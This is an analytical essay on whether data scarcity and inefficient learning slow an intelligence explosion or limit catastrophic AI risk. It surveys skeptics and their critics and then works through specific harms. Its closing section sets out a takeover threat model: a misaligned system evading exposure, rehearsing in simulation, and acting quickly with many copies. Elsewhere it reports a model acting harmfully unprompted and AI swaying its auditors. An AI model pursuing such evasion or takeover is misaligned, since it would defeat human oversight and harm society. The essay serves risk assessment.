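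Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras, they would produce over 300 years of experience per job in four months. That is hundreds of times what a learner as efficient as a person would need to learn a job that takes a person one year, but far less than the 1,000 years that the slow system in the earlier example needed.

Forethought expects some delay. Current models learned today's methods from millions of tutorials and programs that people wrote. A new method invented by an AI system would have no tutorials, so a data-hungry successor may learn it poorly. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". Good training data will also be harder to make once models surpass the experts who now supply it. But if steps that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates. Forethought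 would be surprised if these effects more than doubled the length of the explosion, and it expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within a year afterward.

Reed had already objected to the idea of an efficient learner. He argues that even making learning several orders of magnitude more efficient doesn't help when there is no relevant data, and that researchers can't tell which of two learning algorithms is better without real problems to test them on.

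The first objection is weaker than it seems. A new employee also starts with no data about the firm and gets it by working there. An efficient learner could do the same. It would have to go out into the world to get the data, but that is no reason to think it would learn slowly there. The second objection is stronger. Accounting software and online games differ in many ways, but a computer can run both quickly and as many times as needed. A learner could do well on all such tasks and still be bad at learning from a lawsuit that happens once and takes three years.

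Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, also published before Forethought's essay, adds practical difficulties. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC recorded and narrated their work, the first round of data would take months and probably wouldn't be good enough. He expects such problems to add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, said there are "only so many top red teamers", the experts who attack systems to find their weaknesses, and that rushing the work produces "slop". Transformer also compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours. Developers couldn't let cars crash millions of times, and the work took decades.

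In its reply, Forethought also assumes that AI systems can automate AI research, and acknowledges that a shortage of data might delay this significantly. The SDPO experiment is relevant because an efficient learner would be a new training method, and Sol and Fable 5 failed to invent one. But it would be risky to rely on that failure for long. In August Claude couldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis, and in July forecasters had expected a proof in the 2040s.

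### The time around the loop

People often model an intelligence explosion with an equation in which the growth of AI capability, A, depends on its current level:

**growth of A = k × Aʳ**

If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, A reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. For example, if r is 2, k is 1 and A starts at 1, then A is 1 / (1 − t), which becomes infinite when t reaches 1. Nobody expects A to actually become infinite, but the equation could describe a long period of extremely fast growth before something stops it.

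Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) objects that this equation treats improvement as continuous. In reality, a system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can do anything, so improvement comes in rounds. If the first round takes time T₁, the second T₂ and so on, growth is singular only if both of these conditions hold:

**T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time, and A rises without limit**

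The first condition is that the time per round shrinks toward zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink too slowly, because their total grows without limit. In a 1985 model, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined machines that doubled their own speed in two years, then in one year, then in six months. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into four years.

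If every round of improvement takes the same amount of time, A stays finite on every date, however large the improvement per round. For example, if A starts at 2 and each monthly round squares it, A grows much faster than exponentially and exceeds four billion after five rounds, but it is still finite.

Forethought's two essays treat data and growth separately, but the theorem also applies to data. If each round needs new real-world experience that always takes at least four months to gather, then at most three rounds fit into a year, and growth can't be singular. The table adds this delay to Solomonoff's example.

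| Round | Research time | Finished, without data gathering | Finished, with four months of it per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24 months | Month 24 | Month 28 |
| 2 | 12 months | Month 36 | Month 44 |
| 3 | 6 months | Month 42 | Month 54 |
| 4 | 3 months | Month 45 | Month 61 |
| 5 | 1.5 months | Month 46.5 | Month 66.5 |
| 6 | 0.75 months | Month 47.25 | Month 71.25 |

If the system didn't need to gather data, every later round would finish before month 48. Because it does, each round eventually takes just over four months, even though research time shrinks to almost nothing. Doubling capability each round would then give steady growth of about eightfold a year, though growth could still accelerate if the gains kept getting larger.

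This delay applies only if every round needs new data. Forethought argues that AI researchers can reuse the same data in one experiment after another. If so, an explosion confined to AI research might avoid the delay, and the four months would apply only when the system moved on to other jobs. Training the next model, among other things, would still take time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) names another neglected factor, which is how much of AI research can run in parallel. If experiments have to run in sequence, a million extra researchers won't shorten a round by much.

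A lack of data could also limit how far AI systems improve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists missing training data among the reasons growth might level off, and notes that performance may plateau on tasks where no program can check the answer. Systems could then become almost perfect at mathematics and programming without matching people at everything else. METR's time horizon could even rise to infinity in that case, because it covers only certain kinds of task.

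### Slower, but how much slower?

None of these writers argues that a shortage of data makes an intelligence explosion impossible. Reed says that superintelligence is possible and that he doesn't expect the world to look normal in 50 years. Transformer describes the dispute as mostly about whether an explosion would come within months of automating AI research or after five years, 20 years or longer. A fixed data-gathering time would rule out only growth that becomes infinite at a definite date, which hardly anyone expected.

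Finite growth could still be dangerous. As Forethought points out, if automated research only made progress ten times as fast, with no change in the shape of the curve, a decade of advances would arrive every year. A delay of four months per round would still allow that pace. But a delay of several years for each new field would give governments and safety researchers time to see what the systems did in one field before the systems reached the next.

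How long the delay lasts depends only partly on how efficiently the systems learn. A more efficient learner needs fewer examples, which helps when examples are rare or expensive, but helps less when each example takes a long time to produce. Transformer mentions the search for medicines that slow aging, where an AI system might have to wait 60 years for results. A very efficient learner might need fewer patients in a trial, but it would still have to wait for them to age.

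## Does inefficient learning give grounds for doubting catastrophic risk?

A shortage of data might slow AI down enough for people to respond to it. Some skeptics go further and argue that systems which learn as inefficiently as today's can't cause a catastrophe in the first place. In numbered steps, their argument is:

1. To cause a catastrophe, an AI system would have to succeed in situations that nobody had prepared it for.
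2. Only an efficient learner can succeed in such situations.
3. Current systems are not efficient learners, and scaling them up will not make them so.
4. Therefore current systems will not cause a catastrophe, however much developers scale them up.

"Scaling up" means training bigger models on more data with more computing power. The argument is appealing because people would resist a system that tried to take control of society, and they would keep changing their tactics. A large stock of memorized skills might not help much against unfamiliar tactics.

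The skeptics rely on different parts of this argument, and some of them reach the conclusion by another route.

### Chollet's essay of 2017

In November 2017, two years before he published his formal definition of intelligence, Chollet wrote an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued against the idea that a "seed AI", a system slightly better than people at solving problems, could set off an intelligence explosion by improving itself.

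Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a whole situation, including a body, an upbringing and a culture, and that each species' intelligence is specialized for its own way of life. He doubted that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days. He also wrote that children who grow up without human contact never develop human intelligence. He concluded that improving only the brain would achieve little, just as a faster conveyor belt doesn't raise a factory's output if the rest of the line runs at the old speed.

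He also argued that surroundings limit what even a brilliant mind can do. People with extremely high IQs don't take over the world, and most don't solve great problems. A potential genius born 10,000 years ago never learned to read. On this view, only civilization as a whole can build better AI, and it does so at a roughly constant pace because every advance runs into new bottlenecks.

This argument is more ambitious than the numbered one. If Chollet was right, even a very efficient learner couldn't gain much power quickly, so it wouldn't matter whether current systems are efficient.

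### Cats and teenage drivers

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, relies most on the third premise. He often points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while self-driving cars have needed far more. He has also said that a house cat understands the physical world better than any language model, and that controlling superhuman AI won't be an urgent problem until someone has at least the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a cat.

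The driving example is better evidence than a count of training tokens, because it concerns how much practice a learner needs on a new task. The teenager has had 16 years of seeing and moving, but a frontier model has had long preparation too. The cat example is weaker evidence about risk, because machines don't acquire abilities in the order animals did. A system could be worse than a cat at judging a jump and still be better than most programmers at finding security flaws.

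LeCun blames the method of predicting text, which he thinks will never teach a system how the world works, and he left Meta to start a company that takes a different approach. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which he co-wrote, sets the goal of a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do. He thinks machines can reach that goal, though probably not through language models.

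### Efficiency as a requirement

Some skeptics on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many members worry about AI risk, come closest to accepting the whole argument. They think that a system that needs a million examples where a person needs one isn't AGI, whatever its skills, and that only AGI in this sense could outwit humanity.

They illustrate the point with strategy games. A system that has stopped learning might beat a professional in a match of five games, but in a match of 100 games spread over a month, the professional would find its weaknesses and the system would never correct them. Something like this happened to OpenAI Five soon after its public release.

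The comparison fits a long struggle over who controls a society well, but the argument leaves out catastrophes that would be more like the short match. If an attack does its damage in a few days, it doesn't matter much that the defenders would have won in the second month.

*On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a forum commentary on Patel's 2024 interview with Chollet, is more cautious. It agrees with Chollet on most points but allows that a model with enough in its training data could become good at many tasks without being intelligent in his sense. It expects such a model to cause "economic disruption" more than catastrophe. This depends on the first premise, that a catastrophe takes more than a broad set of stored skills, which the commentary doesn't argue for separately.

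### What a coin can show about general intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the first people to warn about superhuman AI, answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. The reply starts with the theorem that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Chollet had concluded from this theorem that general intelligence does not exist.

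Yudkowsky replies that the real world contains patterns, and that some learners can pick up many more kinds of pattern than others. He uses a rule from the 18th century for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at:

**(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)**

The table compares this rule with a simpler one, which always gives 73%, and with an observant person. Each already has the results of about 100 flips.

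| What the coin has done | Fixed rule | Learning rule | Observant person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 73 heads in 100 flips, in no order | 73% | 72.5% | About 73% |
| 7 heads in 100 flips, in no order | 73% | 7.8% | About 7% |
| Heads, tails, tails, repeated 33 times | 73% | 33.7% | Nearly 100% |

The learning rule does almost as well as the fixed rule on the one coin that suits the fixed rule, and far better on the others. The person does well on all three. None of them would do well in a universe without patterns, but our universe has patterns. This reply succeeds, and Chollet made much the same point about the theorem in his 2019 paper. The reply shows that generality comes in degrees, but not how general a language model is.

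### The Moon and the octopus

Yudkowsky's best-known example is that people, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them to live there. People's methods of reasoning still work on the Moon because it has enough in common with the Earth. So a mind can come from one environment and succeed in a very different one.

The Moon landing refutes the claim that human intelligence works only for the problem of being human. But it doesn't refute the numbered argument, because people are efficient learners. If anything, it supports the second premise. The landing also took some 400,000 workers and years of test flights, which fits Chollet's view that civilization accounts for most of what people achieve.

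Yudkowsky agrees that a learner needs some experience of any new situation, such as controlling an octopus's body, but says that "some" could mean three days or three decades. People can learn to fly airplanes, and they could probably learn to steer an octopus-shaped robot from a console. He also argues that because human children have nearly always grown up among other people, brains that could develop without company had no evolutionary advantage. The failure of isolated children to develop therefore doesn't show that such a brain is impossible.

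Yudkowsky calls the underlying mistake "bounded, therefore harmless". He points out that a supernova isn't infinitely hot, but a fireproof suit still won't protect anyone near it. The logic is hard to fault, and it also applies to the data bottleneck, since needing more data limits a system without making it safe. Judging how tight that limit is requires measurements that Yudkowsky didn't have in 2017.

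### Three days of Go

Chollet had stressed how much people depend on civilization's accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned the board game Go in 2017 from the rules alone. After three days of playing against itself, it had reinvented centuries of Go strategy and could beat the champions, something no human could do alone. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why a future "AGI Zero" couldn't overtake human knowledge of science in the same way.

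AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in those three days, about 19 every second. A dedicated person who played five games a day for 30 years would play about 55,000, so the system used roughly 90 times as much experience. It was a poor learner by the efficiency school's standard, but it surpassed all human knowledge of Go in less time than most beginners take to learn the basics.

This makes it a stronger argument against the second premise than Yudkowsky needed. An inefficient learner can do things that nobody has shown it, as long as it can get experience fast enough. The argument is weaker when applied to science. AlphaGo Zero had a perfect simulator, because the rules of Go fully determine what each move does. Yudkowsky says that civilization also taught itself by "a certain sort of self-play", but civilization had to wait for crops to grow and experiments to finish. Mathematics is more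 like Go than much of the rest of science is, because a computer can check each step of a proof.

### Limits on clever minds

One reply to Chollet's remark about people with high IQs is that all humans have nearly the same kind of brain, so the differences among them reveal little about what other designs could do. Similarly, even the smartest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, but it would have been wrong to infer from this that no primate ever would.

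As for bottlenecks, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers thinking 1,000 times faster while their computers stay the same. They would often have to wait for experiments, so progress might speed up only 50 times, but that is still a lot. He also thinks that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, and that this is why the world economy has kept growing exponentially instead of stopping when some resource ran short.

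These replies show that Chollet hadn't proved an intelligence explosion impossible, but not that one is likely, and Yudkowsky says he isn't trying to argue that it is. They also don't address the claim that current systems learn too slowly, which Chollet's essay hardly discussed.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote a separate response that accepts more of the essay. He agrees that intelligence alone seldom explains why some individuals changed history, and he thinks it unhelpful to treat algorithms as a new species. But he disagrees that progress is linear. He expects it to keep accelerating because scientists use the results of science to do more science. For example, physics produces better computers, which then help physicists.

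Barak also thinks there is a "nontrivial chance" of creating a technology that eventually destroys us, because people already build and deploy systems whose behavior they can't fully predict. Such a system could do great harm without being a general intelligence, an efficient learner or even a single agent. If he is right, the first premise is false for at least some catastrophes, including any that would need only familiar methods.

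### One phrase with two meanings

The conclusion of the numbered argument follows only if "efficient learner" means the same thing in the second and third premises, and it usually doesn't. Neither reply covers this problem.

If an efficient learner is a system that needed little training data, current systems plainly don't qualify. But then there is little reason to believe that only efficient learners can handle surprises. Handling a surprise depends on what the system can do with the few clues it gets, and it may have learned to use clues well by training on an enormous amount of text.

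If an "efficient learner" is a system that needs little experience of a new situation, it is much more plausible that only efficient learners can handle surprises. But then the relevant evidence is how quickly a system learns in new situations, not how much data it was trained on. That evidence has changed, since GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people typically need.

ARC Prize found that frontier models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people do. Before launching the games, it had thought that even an AI that could finish them would need far more exploration than a person, but only brute-force methods still show that gap.

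The skeptics can still defend a narrower version of the third premise. Each game had fixed rules and no opponent trying to mislead the player. A society fighting back would give false clues, change its behavior and punish mistakes, and no one has shown that current models can adapt to that efficiently. This is a reasonable ground for doubting that Astra could take over a country, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that such systems can't cope with novelty at all.

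### When the systems pass the test

In 2024, Chollet's side had simple and striking evidence for the third premise. Language models failed at puzzles that children could do. A Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, and the models could decode it only when that number was common in their training data.

According to the forum commentary, skeptics' core belief was that current methods won't lead to AGI, and their supporting belief was that ordinary benchmarks don't measure progress toward it. Models' high scores on ordinary benchmarks and low scores on Chollet's puzzles were consistent with both beliefs. When Patel mentioned that a Google model could translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, Chollet answered that a model capable of such generalization would also do well on his puzzles, which are far simpler.

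The models now do well on his puzzles. Another forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, had said that failing that harder set would show that a system wasn't AGI, though solving it wouldn't be enough to show that it was. By September 2026, OpenAI's Astra had scored 95% on it.

The puzzles mattered for safety because failing them was evidence that AI systems couldn't adapt, and therefore that people had time. A pass takes that evidence away, even though skeptics can consistently reply that passing a one-way test doesn't show that a system is intelligent, and are right as a matter of definition. Anyone who still wants to rely on AI systems' inability to adapt needs another test that the systems fail.

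### Not this way, not yet or not at all

Even a good argument against catastrophic risk gives limited reassurance if it depends on three uncertain premises. If someone is 80% sure of each premise and the premises are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If the risk is zero when all three are true and unchanged otherwise, the argument cuts the person's estimate of the risk roughly in half. To cut it to a tenth, they would have to be nearly 97% sure of each premise.

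The argument also mentions current systems and one way of improving them. People who want a broader conclusion have to add something.

| Conclusion about catastrophe | What it needs besides the three premises | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not with this method | Nothing | Developers keep changing the method |
| Not yet | Nobody will find an efficient method soon | Several well-funded groups are looking for one |
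| Not at all | Machines can't learn efficiently, or couldn't gain much power if they did | People learn efficiently and gained a great deal of power over other species |

The first conclusion is the easiest to defend but may offer little reassurance. Chollet said in his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". Even if he is right, AI could still become much better at handling new situations by other means. OpenAI's o3 had already done so in December 2024 with the help of reinforcement learning and long reasoning before each answer. A skeptic who said that scaling alone would never produce Astra may have been right, but OpenAI still built it, and credits years of work on reinforcement learning and post-training as well as pretraining.

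"Not yet" is a forecast of slow progress, and such forecasts have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, and a reader who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done fairly well. This record makes it hard to justify the near-certainty of some forum skeptics, who put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in 1,000. The trend could still break, so the next forecast of slow progress may turn out to be right.

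The timing is also harder to predict if the skeptics are right that current methods won't lead to AGI. Scaling takes new data centers and power stations, which outsiders can see years in advance. If AGI instead requires a new idea, a small team might find it in 2027, or nobody might find it for 30 years. Once found, it could run on the computers that companies have already built for today's models, so there may be less warning.

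Only Chollet, in his 2017 essay, really argues for "not at all", and his later work is the best evidence that he doesn't hold that view of AGI itself. In 2025 he co-founded Ndea to build machines that learn as efficiently as people. He wants his puzzles to speed up progress toward AGI, because he thinks language models led the field away from it. He told Patel in 2024 that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years. Someone can believe that machines will learn efficiently and still deny that they will improve themselves explosively, but this position gives no reason to think they will lack the adaptability a catastrophe might require.

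### How Chollet's forecasts moved

Chollet publicly changed his mind after o3's result on his first puzzles, writing that the model could adapt to new tasks in a way OpenAI's GPT models had not. Willison (2024) quotes his conclusion: "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3." The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path* reports that he still thought enlarging models had run its course and that the field was turning to systems that can adapt to new problems. By then he expected AGI around the early 2030s, which is later than some AI companies predict but within the working lives of the people now planning for it.

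When ARC Prize launched its games in March 2026, Chollet expected a frontier model to master them in about a year, depending on how directly developers targeted the test. It took six months, and after OpenAI released Astra, he wrote that this was about twice as fast as he had anticipated and that the new models would challenge views people had formed by using older ones. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), drawing on The Decoder, reports that he also now expects AGI sooner, but gives no new date.

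A faster than expected result on one test is modest evidence about AGI, and Chollet had allowed for developers targeting the test. But he designed it to expose the weakness that the skeptical argument depends on, and he knows that weakness better than almost anyone. If he was wrong by a factor of two about how long it would last, other people should be wary of relying on it to persist.

Gary Marcus, another longtime critic of language models, reacted to Astra similarly. He called it a genuine advance, though he doesn't consider it AGI and still expects many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world. But because OpenAI has said little about how Astra works, he is less confident about what it can do and what new risks it may bring, and he wrote that he doubts "the world is ready."

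## Which catastrophic harms would need a fast learner?

The skeptical argument depends on the assumption that any AI catastrophe would require success in situations that nobody had prepared the system for. That assumption is easier to judge for one kind of harm at a time, by asking what the system must learn once the act has begun, how many tries it gets and who is trying to stop it. A system must learn quickly if it gets only one try against opponents who keep changing tactics, but not if it can fail 10,000 times with little consequence.

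| Harm | What the system must learn during the act | Tries | Opponents | Does it need a fast learner? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattack | The layout and weak points of each network | Thousands, at little cost | Organizations, some with poor defenses | Not for most damage, but perhaps for a long, contested attack |
| Biological misuse | Little, because a person does the laboratory work | Few and slow | Security and health services | Probably not |
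| Mass persuasion | What interests each listener | Millions of conversations | Rival campaigns, and people who stop listening | No |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Each job as it changes | Years of ordinary use | Citizens, if they organize | Only for the jobs that change fastest |
| Takeover by a misaligned system | How people respond to the attempt | Perhaps one | A society fighting back | Disputed |

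Most of the available evidence concerns harms far smaller than a catastrophe, such as stolen data or changed opinions. A system that can cause these harms may be unable to cause a catastrophe.

### Cyberattack

Criminals and governments already use AI agents to attack computer networks. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining software designed to test an organization's own defenses with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents were faster, cheaper and more persistent than people without such tools. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC said the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

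This harm comes from crystallized skill. A forgotten access key might once have gone unnoticed for years because nobody had time to look for it, but an agent can find it in minutes. The NCSC also found that the agents learn instantly from their failures, but they can do a lot of damage even if they learn little. An agent that gets into only one network in 1,000 would get into about 20 if it tried 20,000, and the failed attempts would use little more than computing time. Failed attempts do make the attacks easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier. It thinks standard security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen.

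A well-defended network has fewer old mistakes to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test on a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result shows what they can do but not whether the public versions would do it for a criminal.

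Astra also did far better than Sol on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Finding an attack route that nobody planted takes some learning on the spot, so quick learning within the context window may help against well-defended targets. The comparison can't establish this, because Astra is stronger than Sol in many other ways.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the NCSC called the test result a "major step change" and urged organizations to revisit their risk assessments. A week earlier, the NCSC had found nothing new in the real attacks. The two findings are compatible because attackers don't need the best models while so many networks have old weaknesses that are easy to exploit.

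Defenders also benefit from AI. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that the project behind Linux's core software had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. But an NCSC technology chief expects attackers to gain more in the short term, because automated defenses aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

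NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years. Even a successful attack would usually fall far short of mass death, because engineers would start repairs at once. To kill a very large number of people, an attacker would probably have to stop essential services in many places and keep them stopped. The attacker could prepare the opening strike in advance, but keeping services down would mean reacting to unforeseen repairs and workarounds. A fast learner would have a real advantage in doing that, though the attacker wouldn't need one if the opening strike overwhelmed the repair crews.

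### Biological misuse

Models have a lot of stored knowledge about biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR by a researcher who then helped test whether such knowledge helps beginners in a laboratory.

That test was a randomized trial with 153 novices. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave one group access to language models and the other only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attempted laboratory tasks relevant to biosecurity. About four people (5.2%) in the group with language models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the other group. With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but it is good evidence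 that the models of mid-2025 couldn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers.

The results are very different when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert results. The models often scored even higher on their own, so the novices weren't getting as much out of them as they could have.

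The two studies are consistent if beginners now struggle more with manual skill than with knowledge. The person's ability to learn would then matter more than the model's. A model that learned more efficiently would still need someone to do the physical work, and even a very inefficient learner could explain what it had stored.

Neither study establishes how large the danger is. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial are more than a year old, and a trial of beginners can't show how much a model would help someone who already has laboratory training. Most attempts at misuse would probably fail or do limited damage. Biological misuse could still cause a catastrophe because some diseases spread without further help from whoever released them. Deaths could continue without the person or the model having to outwit the health services.

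### Mass persuasion

In experiments, AI now persuades people better than experts do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 19,000 text conversations, most of them about British policies. AI models moved opinion 4.6 percentage points more than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with the different groups of human persuaders. In a separate test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

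The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they can deliver. Their replies averaged 294 words and started almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. The models were again using crystallized skill, in the form of facts and arguments they already had, and didn't need to learn much about each listener in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes.

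But the participants had agreed to take part. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use with 3,160 people. For some of them, a chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

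The 2026 US midterm elections fit this conclusion. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) cites a campaign whose chatbots texted voters and got replies from 1.7% of them. Only 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or at most about one in 300 of the voters texted. He also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls predicted. That is weaker evidence, because many other things affect an election and the advertising might have prevented an even worse result.

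A one-point shift could decide a close election. That would be serious damage, but voters can usually reverse it at the next election. Persuasion is more likely to contribute to a catastrophe than to cause one alone. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned system could influence the people who audit it. It would have to persuade a few suspicious experts instead of millions of voters, and a clumsy attempt might expose it. The ability to learn from very little evidence what convinces a particular person would be much more useful there than in a mass campaign.

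### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control of society without any attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to function. People can influence these institutions deliberately by voting and boycotting, but the institutions' dependence on them may matter more. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials to carry out their decisions, and soldiers and police, who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

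If AI does this work better or more cheaply, employers who keep using people will fall behind those who don't, and governments will face similar pressure from rival states. As wages shrink, people lose their influence as customers and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments can give less attention to their citizens. With automated police and armies, leaders would also no longer risk having their orders refused.

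Trying to fix one part of the problem can make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy food again, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs them. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live well but have little say in what happens. In the worst one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to meet their basic needs.

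This can happen without any AI system seeking power or outwitting anybody. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of risk as unintentional and caused by many agents instead of one. The systems only have to do the jobs well enough for employers to prefer them, which is what an economic-work definition is meant to measure. Slow learning is a limited obstacle because every copy can share the same training and developers have years to retrain the systems as the jobs change.

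Slow learning could still affect how far the process goes. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. If systems that need a lot of data never mastered jobs that change quickly or depend on one firm's private knowledge, the people in those jobs might keep considerable bargaining power. But a government that replaced only its soldiers, police and officials, who make up a small part of the workforce, would already have removed an important limit on its power.

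The main objection, which Tom Davidson makes in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that the argument doesn't explain how *everyone* would lose control. If machines do all the work, their income goes to their owners, who are people. The owners could use AI to invest the money, and governments could tax it. Davidson agrees that power might end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials. But they would have strong reasons to keep it, and if their AI systems were honest and obedient, the systems would warn them before they lost it.

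Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of the argument either involve misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people. He guesses that either outcome is about ten times more likely than well-aligned AI disempowering all humans. One reply is that formal ownership doesn't guarantee control. Officials in the UK still collect taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't set the rates or decide how the money is spent. Property rights also mean little unless a government enforces them.

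Davidson's objection makes a complete loss of human control look less likely. It is much less reassuring for the majority who would lose their influence to a small elite, even though rule by a few people isn't strictly a loss of *human* control. The objection concerns who owns the AI systems and whether those systems obey, not how efficiently they learn.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios leave out resistance. They include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, although people who expected to lose their influence would probably organize against it. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. Resistance could also turn a gradual process into an open conflict, and the people using AI to stay in power would then need AI that can deal with opponents who adapt.

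### Takeover by a misaligned system

The harm that most plausibly requires an efficient learner is a misaligned system seizing control against resistance. Such a system might get only one attempt, because people who noticed would try to shut it down and would guard its successors more closely. It would also have no examples to learn from, since no AI system has taken over a society. Its opponents would change their tactics, hide their plans and give it false information.

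Suppose the system has to learn how its opponents behave by trying things on them, and each try has a probability q of exposing it. If it needs m tries, its chance of learning enough without exposure is:

**(1 − q)ᵐ**

If q is 5%, a fast learner that needs three tries has an 86% chance of avoiding exposure, while a slow learner that needs 100 has a 0.6% chance. Running more copies doesn't solve this problem. The copies can share what they learn, but the exposure of one would put people on guard against all of them. This makes a takeover different from ordinary hacking, where an agent that fails against one company can move on to the next.

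The strongest counterargument is that a slow learner could practice in simulation, since only tries against real opponents carry this risk. If it could make 97 of its 100 tries in a simulation, it would have the same 86% chance as the fast learner. A system planning a takeover could practice as AlphaGo Zero did, with copies of itself playing the defenders. But a society is much harder to simulate than a board game, and a system that had never fought a government might not know which parts of its simulated government were wrong until it made a real attempt.

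Broad knowledge could also reduce the number of tries a model needs. Its training data covers centuries of wars, coups and frauds, as well as many organizations' emergency procedures, so a situation that would be new to any one person might be fairly familiar to the model. Speed would help too, because opponents need time to adapt. If thousands of copies of the model acted together and finished within hours, people would mostly have to rely on plans they had already made.

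Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that a system that needed enormous amounts of training data may still need few tries in a new situation. But those games had no opponents, and what Astra did in a simulated network is much easier than controlling a country.

AI models already act harmfully without human direction. The UK AI Security Institute reported a case from one of its own tests in October 2026. According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, the institute credited human review and good security practice with limiting the damage. The case is evidence that a model may do harm nobody asked for, which a takeover would require, but not that any current model could carry one out.

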